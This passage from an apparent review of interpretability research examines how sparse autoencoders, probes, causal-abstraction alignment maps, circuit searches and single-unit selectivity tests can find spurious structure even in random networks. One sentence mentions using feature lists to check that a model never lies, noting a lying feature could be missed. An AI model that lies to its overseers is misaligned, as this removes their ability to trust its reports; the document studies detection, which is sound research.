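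The ties on causal editing are less informative than they look. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves the others intact. On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The latents there may have been of little use for editing, regardless of how the SAE learned them.

### How much a direction can learn within 37 degrees

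A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A soft-frozen direction at that limit has the form

*d* = 0.8 *d*₀ + 0.6 *u*

where *d*₀ is its random start and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can therefore give every latent a component of 0.6 along a direction that it has learned.

Random directions do much worse. The formula for the best chance correlation also applies here, with dimensions in place of examples. The best of 73,728 random directions matches a given direction in 2,304 dimensions with a cosine of about √(22.4/2,304), or 0.1, while a soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine six times as high.

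Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. They concluded that the soft-frozen SAE could hardly align with real features and must be making efficient use of nearly random directions. The calculation is right, but it rules out only matches of 0.8 or better. Latents can be useful with weaker matches, especially in groups. If ten equally active latents each have a component of 0.6 along the same feature, those components add up while the random parts mostly cancel, and the sum of the latents has a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature.

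Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit. The table combines those results with the frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
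| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | – | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues infer that probing and editing tests are insensitive to learning, because scores change little between limits of 0.95 and 0.80. But the frozen row suggests that editing scores do respond to learning. A turn of at most 18 degrees closes about three quarters of the editing gap between the frozen and fully trained SAEs, and more than half of the gap in variance explained. Since much of the learning can happen through such small turns, the soft-frozen SAE is better described as mildly restricted than as random.

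(The frozen decoder in the first table explains more variance, 0.57 instead of 0.43, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution fitted to Gemma's activations. Even that baseline has some information about the model.)

The way ordinary SAEs train gives some support to their view. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, though most of its directions had barely moved. Evidently, an SAE can reconstruct well without finding features precisely.

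### What the probing scores measure

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin made two damaged copies of a published SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One copy kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions, so each latent added the wrong direction. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents about the same.

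| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, five latents, larger collection of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or labels because both tests use only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder baselines have a freely trained encoder, so their good scores on these two tests don't show that an SAE can do well without learning. Only the frozen encoder and Chanin's random SAE test whether it can, and both score clearly lower than a trained SAE.

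Still, 0.74 is well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, since some of tens of thousands of latents are bound to correlate with a concept by chance. Correlations that exist only in the training sample can't explain the score, because SAEBench reports accuracy on held-out examples, where they would do no better than guessing. They would also be weak on the training examples themselves. With 1,000 examples, the best of 73,728 noise latents would have a correlation of about 0.15 with the concept, or roughly 56% accuracy, whereas the frozen encoder reached 64% with one latent.

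The surplus must therefore come from real information in Gemma's activations. A random encoder is a random projection followed by a threshold. A concept such as the programming language of a passage probably affects the activations along many dimensions, so many random directions pick up part of it. The SAE again inherits structure, but from a trained model's activations instead of directly from the text.

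With more random directions to choose from, the best one will by chance align slightly better with the concept, and that advantage persists on new examples. But in 2,304 dimensions, going from 16,384 directions to 73,728 raises the best cosine only from 0.092 to 0.099. Consistent with this, Chanin's random SAE and the much larger frozen-encoder SAE had similar five-latent scores, 0.74 and 0.73, although the two experiments used somewhat different tasks.

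The appropriate baseline for five-latent probing is the random SAE's score of about 0.74, not the 0.5 expected from guessing. The original SAE beat guessing by 0.36, and the random SAE achieved about two thirds of that gain. Randomising Gemma as well would show how much of the random SAE's score depends on Gemma's training and how much on the text.

Small gaps on these tests are hard to interpret. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and estimated that two single-run scores for one-latent probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs, but their fully trained SAE's score still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.026.

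### Recovering features that the researchers planted

Since Gemma's true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. Each data point was a weighted sum of about 20 features. To match the data, they gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

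In the simpler version, all features were equally common. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. TopK, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents for each data point, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter rule, which leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild the data.

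In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE could explain much of the variance without finding the rest.

TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simple data.

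In its February 2026 abstract, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and "fail at their core task", and concluded that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing limits the result to three of four designs and concludes that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The experiments support this narrower conclusion much better, since weak tests don't show that the SAEs themselves are bad.

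### Features with a hierarchy

The features in that test were independent, which is unrealistic. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger data set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to a hierarchy, so a feature for golden retrievers, for example, can be active only if the feature for dogs is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because they assumed that real models also have more features than an SAE has latents.

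No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it catches. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88, while probes trained on the true labels reached 0.97. A weighted sum could therefore read the features accurately, but the SAEs lost some of this information even though every feature was a single direction. Part of the loss may come from the narrow dictionary, which makes latents more likely to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem a good SAE should solve.

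Again, SAEs that reconstructed the data well did not necessarily recover its features well. Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the data from smaller portions of their dictionary as well as from the whole, had the best latents but rather poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

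Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this data. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With a few thousand random directions in place of the latents, the average would be about 0.14, so all four had learned something. Matryoshka came last here but first in the experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two teams trained their SAEs and measured recovery differently, so it is still unclear which design recovers features best.

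Because the true features in this data are known, Chanin could also check benchmark scores against actual recovery for 35 SAEs. Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary at least partly covered. But scores reached a ceiling early. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore help to rank SAEs, but a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

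Another test did worse. It measures how much switching off the latents linked to a probe's bias reduces that bias. Chanin included an artificial SAE with the true direction and activity of every feature it covered. At the test's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the artificial one.

### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovers a model's features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should recover the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity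 of at least 0.7 in each.

SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160m shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap and longer training increased it.

The overlap also depends on the SAE's design. These were TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs of older designs, which penalise activity instead. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used an older design and smaller dictionaries, reported that over 90% of latents were shared. The near-perfect recovery of equally common artificial features by TopK SAEs therefore gives little reason to expect them to find a unique set of features in a language model.

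An overlap of 30 or 42% is low for a method that might be expected to find *the* features of a model, but it is far more than chance would produce. The best match for a given direction among 33,000 random ones in Pythia's 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16. The shared latents also count against the idea that SAEs stay close to their random starts. Suppose two soft-frozen latents with unrelated starts both turn as far as they can towards the same feature. Each has a component of 0.6 along it, so their cosine with each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Many of Pythia's latents passed 0.7, so they must have learned more than that. (Those SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which may have stayed closer to their starts.)

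Latents that differ between seeds can still be meaningful. Shared latents had better label scores on average, but many unshared ones scored well too. One unshared latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE was active on short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

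The differences between SAEs trained with different seeds look like a case of non-identifiability, where the training objective has many good solutions and the random start determines which one an SAE reaches. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They mention the hope that a complete list could help verify safety properties, such as that a model will never lie. But if an investigator finds no latent for lying in one SAE, another SAE with a different seed might still contain one.

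## Controlled experiments: causal explanations of random networks

Probes and SAEs can find information in a network that the network never uses. To test whether it is used, an investigator can change the information and observe the output. If BERT relies on the sentiment encoded in layer 4, replacing it with the sentiment of another review should change the output predictably. In a random network, the same replacement should not change the output in a meaningful way, because the output is useless to begin with. Many researchers therefore expected interventions to overcome the weaknesses of probing. This expectation is reasonable for simple interventions, but it fails when the investigator also trains a flexible model to find what to change.

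### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network computes (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and an investigator suspects that a certain group of units carries the sum *a* + *b*. The investigator first runs the network on a source input, (4 + 1) × 2, and records the group's activations. The investigator then runs the network on a base input, (1 + 2) × 3, for which it would normally output 9, but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the group carries the sum, the network multiplies 5 by 3 and outputs 15, which isn't the right answer to either input.

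This is an interchange intervention. The prediction of 15 comes from an algorithm the investigator wrote, in which the sum is a variable. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the two agree after every swap, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

Networks often spread a variable over a whole layer, so there may be no separate group of units to swap. In that case, investigators use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a layer's activation vector into a new vector of the same length. They choose some entries of the new vector to stand for the variable, take those entries from the source run and the rest from the base run, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. The network then continues its computation from the converted activations.

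Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains the map φ to maximize IIA while keeping the network's weights fixed. The original version allows only linear maps, which essentially rotate the activation space. Like a probe, the map has its own weights and learns from examples, but it also produces new activations for the network to process. A powerful map can therefore influence the output that serves as evidence.

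### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
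- For every layer and every possible output, some activation vector leads to that output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is realistic even without training. Sutter and colleagues show that it holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, which agrees with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues.

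The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can implement the algorithm itself. Each input produces a distinct activation vector, so φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and puts the right value of the variable into the chosen entries. After a swap, the new vector usually combines entries that no single input would produce together. The inputs don't determine what φ⁻¹ returns for such a combination, so it can return activations that make the later layers give the required output. Such activations exist by the third assumption.

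The last assumption means that the theorem does not strictly cover random networks. If the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing and φ⁻¹ returns the original activations. The network then gives its own answer, which is usually wrong for a random network. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training might never find it. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether alignment maps can produce dead-salmon artifacts in practice.

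### Who gets the mango?

Sutter and colleagues began with a small network that takes four short vectors as input. The right answer is "yes" if the first two vectors match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. On a network with random weights, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They then tested Pythia models on indirect object identification. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. If an investigator replaces that variable with its value from a sentence with the opposite order, the model should answer "Kristi".

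The non-linear map was a small reversible neural network with eight layers, applied to the middle layer of each Pythia model. On held-out sentences, it reached an IIA of almost 100% for random models of every size, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Taken at face value, this would mean that an untrained model uses the order of the names to determine who gets the mango.

The two smallest models failed to learn the task after full training, yet the algorithm could still be aligned with them. The map did worse on the trained versions of these models than on the random ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

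With the random models, the map probably learned the task itself. Random layers preserve the names and their order, so the map can extract both and produce activations from which the remaining random layers output the right name. The experiment shows that a trained map can make a random network follow the algorithm, not that the network already followed it.

In the small network, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first vector into a variable and computes the answer from there. This attempt failed, with IIA staying around 50% for every kind of map. They suspect that their maps were too small, because the network's activations seem to contain the vector.

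### Restricting the map

A linear map, by contrast, came close to perfect IIA on the language task only after the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained. During training, its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. An investigator who allowed only linear maps would therefore have avoided the error about the random model.

This protection is incomplete. Linear maps sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter et al. also cite earlier work by Geiger et al. and Arora et al. in which causal abstraction methods sometimes did better than chance on random models.

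A linear map can also miss a variable that the network does represent. In the trained network for matching vectors, IIA with a linear map was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network represents the two comparisons only in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. IIA cannot distinguish whether the third layer represents the comparisons in a non-linear form or the non-linear map computed them itself.

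Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map is appropriate if there is good reason to think that a network stores a variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, a problem that probing researchers never solved either.

In their experiments with the 410-million-parameter model, the eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. Training therefore made the algorithm easier to align with the model. An investigator could report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA in the trained model and in random copies of it, similar to the comparison Voita and Titov made with description length. A large difference would be evidence of learning even if a sufficiently complex map succeeds on both.

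### A direction that the network does not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) described how even a linear map can mislead in a trained network. A network with three hidden units is enough to show this. For an input *x*, let the units' activations be *x*, 0 and *x*, and let the output be twice the second unit plus the third. The output then equals *x*, and only the third unit contributes to it, because the first unit has no connection to the output and the second unit's activation is zero for every input.

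An investigator takes *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 3 as the source:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base with unit 1 from the source | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with unit 2 from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 from the source | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Swapping either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output. But swapping the activation along the diagonal direction between them gives exactly the source's output for any pair of inputs, so IIA along this direction is 100%. The swap raises both units by 1, because moving along the diagonal changes them equally, and this activates a connection that is dormant in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion, since the direction appears to carry *x* to the output when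 only the third unit does so in normal use.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the definition is too broad because it also counts explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable as illusions. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how that group trained and evaluated its maps. They also pointed out that an explanation that meets the definition of an illusion can still predict the effects of interventions and help people control the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, consider the debate settled once each side says what it wants from an explanation.

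Intervening on the diagonal direction can change the network's output, but the network does not normally compute its output through that direction, since the second unit is always zero without the intervention. No input produces the activations 2, 1 and 1, so comparing activations after a swap with those from ordinary inputs would have revealed the problem.

### New inputs and random controls

The best defence of causal abstraction is that investigators can restrict and check it. They can limit the map between the network and the proposed algorithm, test it on inputs unlike those it learned from, and run the same search on random networks. Arora and colleagues, for example, adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to measure how easily an intervention method learns arbitrary labels.

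The almost perfect IIA in the mango experiment came from held-out sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names instead of a general rule about their order.

This makes new names a much better test than new sentences, but a low score alone doesn't distinguish a random network from a trained one, because a map might memorise names in both. The test gives evidence of learning if a map for the trained network passes and an equally complex map for random copies fails.

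Generalisation is also only a practical safeguard. The theorem covers all inputs at once, so for any network that meets its assumptions, there is a map that would make the wrong algorithm pass every test. Investigators rely on such a map being too hard to learn from a limited number of examples. That seems likely for most algorithms, but nobody has proved how generally it is true.

### Two sufficient pathways

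An investigator can avoid alignment maps by searching for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections. To test a circuit, the investigator replaces the activations of everything outside it, for instance with zeros, averages or values from another input, and checks whether the output stays the same. A circuit that passes this test is usually called faithful, but often many different circuits pass.

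The simplest case is a network that copies its input *X* to two nodes, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Méloux and colleagues showed that three circuits reproduce its output perfectly, that two of these tie for smallest, and that only intervening on the nodes narrows the choice to one.

Suppose *X* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the investigator tests each circuit by setting every node outside it to 0. The table gives the share of inputs for which each circuit predicts the wrong output, with and without interventions:

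| Circuit | No intervention | *A* set to 0 | *A* set to 1 | *B* set to 0 | *B* set to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| *A* alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *B* alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both nodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the circuit with *A* alone ignores *B*, so it is wrong half the time when the investigator sets *B* to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes is correct on every question, so the explanation is now identifiable.

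More generally, as long as some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the list of perfect explanations, while admitting more kinds of explanation can only lengthen it. Unrestricted alignment maps are an extreme case, since they admit so many explanations that even all possible swaps fail to rule out a wrong algorithm.

### Every explanation of a small network

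Real training might avoid the redundancy seen in toy examples, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They ran two searches. The first started from circuits. They listed every subnetwork, kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and tried to label each unit in them with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The second started from algorithms. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and tried to match each gate to a set of units so that IIA was 100%.

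The first search found 85 perfect circuits. They had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Neither the location of the computation nor the algorithm was unique by the standards of either search.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer spare units.

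A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Searching the whole network would have been infeasible.

The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest, because many of them are closely related. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 ways to label one circuit. Two of these differ only in a single unit, labeled "*P* or *Q*" in one and "*P*" in the other. Here *P* means that the inputs are not both 1, and *Q* means that both are 0. *Q* implies *P*, so the two labels agree on every possible input. An investigator could tell them apart only by forcing *Q* to be true and *P* to be false. Similarly, two of the four algorithms that matched this network use the same units and differ only in which activations count as 0 and which count as 1.

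Other explanations differ in substance. In the same network, either of two units in the first layer could serve as the OR gate, much like *A* and *B* in the example with two pathways. Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. Someone who only needs to predict or control a network may be content with any of several good explanations. But an investigator who publishes "the circuit" for a behaviour is usually claiming that it isn't just one of several.

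In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues add that these exhaustive searches also find incompatible explanations in random networks. This is less surprising for networks this small, because even an untrained network computes some function of its two inputs if a cut-off turns its output into 0 or 1. A search through logic gates may then find several ways to build that function. "This network computes NOR" could therefore be a true description of a random network, and the artifact would be to conclude that the network had learned NOR or that the function served any purpose.

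### When the search builds the mechanism

A search for a subnetwork can also create a mechanism that the full network never displayed. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues started with a large image network whose weights were random, and never changed those weights. They gave each connection a score, kept only the connections with the highest scores, and trained the scores so that the remaining subnetwork classified photographs correctly. One subnetwork had fewer weights than ResNet-34, a trained network, but was equally accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

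Choosing among random weights can replace training because there are so many combinations to choose from. Suppose twenty units send the same number to an output, each through a random weight between −1 and 1. An investigator who can delete any of the units can choose from about a million subsets, each with its own total weight. If the desired total is 0.5, some subset will usually come within about 0.00001 of it. In a network with millions of connections, the list of deletions can store a lot of information about the training photographs.

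The resulting subnetwork does classify photographs. But it would be false to claim that the search uncovered how the random network already classified them, because the network's answers were useless before the selection.

How far this applies to circuit search depends on the selection criterion. The search can build a mechanism of its own if it keeps whatever solves the task best. Selecting for whatever best reproduces the full network's output does not favor building one in a random network, because the outputs being reproduced are useless for the task. The number of possible circuits also matters. For example, 14 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) have only 16,384 possible subsets, far too few to store a method for classifying photographs.

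### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two different circuits need not mean that a network has two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five trained Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The experiment varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, with four frequency levels and a mixed control. Running an automated circuit search three times for each combination of model and condition gave 75 circuits.

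Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent subsets of connections, and they call the apparent differences between circuits phantom specialization. Circuits for rare words were consistently larger, for example, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one level of frequency also helped with words from the others. In all models except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words confirmed that the model's internal representations were interchangeable. Repeated searches under the same condition also produced different circuits.

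Finding no differences is informative only if the tests could have detected them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Separate tests had shown that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the circuits differed in function as well as structure. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about one to three percentage points.

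A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how investigators run it. Many keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In these experiments, doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

When many circuits are available, the score used to choose between them matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two scores to compare circuits of equal size on four language-model tasks. The first, faithfulness, measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. The second measured how often the circuit gave the same answers as the model on new prompts (or, for one task, a correct answer). Across four automated search methods, the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on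 the second score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

Some disagreement is normal, because a circuit can match the probabilities well and still get close decisions wrong. But the activations that replace the rest of the network also had a large effect. Geng and colleagues made pairs of circuits by altering a known circuit for a task in which the model must give a year later than a given one. Faithfulness was higher for the worse circuit 4.4% of the time when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and 53.4% of the time when they were zeros. The parts of a circuit compute with whatever they receive, so a circuit can score well because it works on unusual inputs. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that Geng and colleagues had picked for this test.

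Their measure of behaviour is also limited because it too requires replacing everything outside the circuit, always with activations from other prompts. It can show that one circuit reproduces the model's answers better than another, but not which circuit the intact model uses.

### What a finite number of interventions can establish

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when interventions can settle a claim about a mechanism at all. They consider the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false, and measure how much information each trial gives, on average, to tell it apart from the real one. They call this quantity *D*\*. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, and the investigator accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, then

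average number of trials needed ≥ ln(1/α) / *D*\*

With α = 0.05 and *D*\* = 0.01, for example, the investigator needs at least 300 trials on average.

If an investigator observes only the inputs and outputs of the network with two pathways, *D*\* is zero for the claim that both nodes matter, because a network that used *A* alone would behave identically. An investigator who can intervene can distinguish the two networks in a single trial by setting *B* to 1 while *X* is 0.

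He and colleagues applied the theory to claims about which small sets of attention heads carry the information for an answer. They registered 223 claims, most of them about circuits, in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, along with the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 claims, and 89% of those needed a number of trials within the predicted range.

A certificate of this kind covers only the stated claim. If the claim is that some set of at most three heads passes an interchange test, certifying one such set doesn't rule out others. The certificate also can't show that the test was appropriate, so an investigator who first trained a flexible alignment map to pass the test could still have been misled.

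However, researchers can sometimes check directly whether a small set of whole heads is unique. He and colleagues studied the same task of choosing between two names in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They also studied five models of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass the test. In each of the other five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed. At a stricter threshold, some of these five models needed three heads instead of two, although all were at least 98.9% accurate at the task.

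## Observation of single units: face, number and place cells in untrained networks

Neuroscientists often describe a brain cell by what makes it fire. Some cells in a monkey's visual cortex fire more for faces than for other objects, some in its prefrontal cortex fire most for a particular number of items, and some in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers can search an artificial network for similar units by showing it many images, recording every unit's activation and keeping the units that pass a test for selectivity. This method finds face, number and place units even in networks with random weights, and it uses no trained probe, dictionary or alignment map that could account for the result.

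### Faces

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) screened AlexNet, a 2012 image network with five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and each filter at each position counts as a unit. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 filters at 13 × 13 positions, or 43,264 units.

Baek and colleagues gave the network random weights and showed it 200 images from each of six classes: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They kept a unit if it responded significantly more to faces than to any non-face class, at *P* < 0.001 and without correcting for the number of units tested. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units met this criterion, which is 0.58% of the layer. In the first layer the share was 0.008%.

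Like face cells, the selected units also responded less to upside-down faces, and their preference for faces persisted through moderate changes in size, position and angle. Baek and colleagues also built the image that each unit responded to most. These images had a face-like layout even when the method used only light and dark blobs, which ruled out photographs as the source of the layout.

The units' preference for faces was reportedly about as strong as that of monkey cells. One test showed no significant difference (*P* = 0.077), but another showed that the two distributions differed (*P* = 0.00025).

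### Numbers

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) reported number-selective units in a network trained only to recognise objects, in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*. They used three sets of images showing between 1 and 30 items. The first set had dots of random size and spacing. The second kept the dots' total area and density the same for every number, and the third used various shapes spread over an equal overall area. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers, for a total of 336 images.

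A unit counted as number-selective if the number of items significantly affected its response (*p* < 0.01), while neither the image set nor the interaction between set and number did (*p* > 0.01). Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria.

The five researchers who did the face study also found number-selective units in a random network (*Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021). Their abstracts for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) describe an AlexNet with shuffled weights and three sets of patterns of 1 to 30 dots. According to a summary by KAIST, their university, the selectivity comes from units in earlier layers whose activations rise or fall steadily with the number of dots.

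A small example shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose that one unit's activation is how many more than 10 dots an image has, and another's is how many fewer than 10 it has. A unit in the next layer gives both a weight of −1, adds a constant of 4 and turns negative sums into zero. Its activation is 4 for 10 dots, 2 for 8 or 12, and 0 for 6 or 14. It would look like a detector for the number 10, although the network was never trained to count.

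Other groups have also found number-selective units in untrained networks. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied Nasr and colleagues' screen to a random version of the same network, and 12.8% of units passed, more than in the trained one. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that a third of the number-selective units in an untrained network responded most to an image with no items.

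### Places

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, moved a camera around a square area in a virtual laboratory and took 24 views at each of 289 positions (6,936 images). They fed the images to three image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), testing each with weights trained to recognise objects and with random weights.

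They then classified units by criteria from neuroscience. For place units, they looked for connected regions of high activation that covered at least 10 points on the map and at most half of it. For border units, they compared the average activation near each wall with the average in the centre. For head-direction units, they measured how strongly activation depended on viewing direction. Many units at every depth of the trained VGG-16 qualified, and most responded to both place and direction. The random networks also contained such units.

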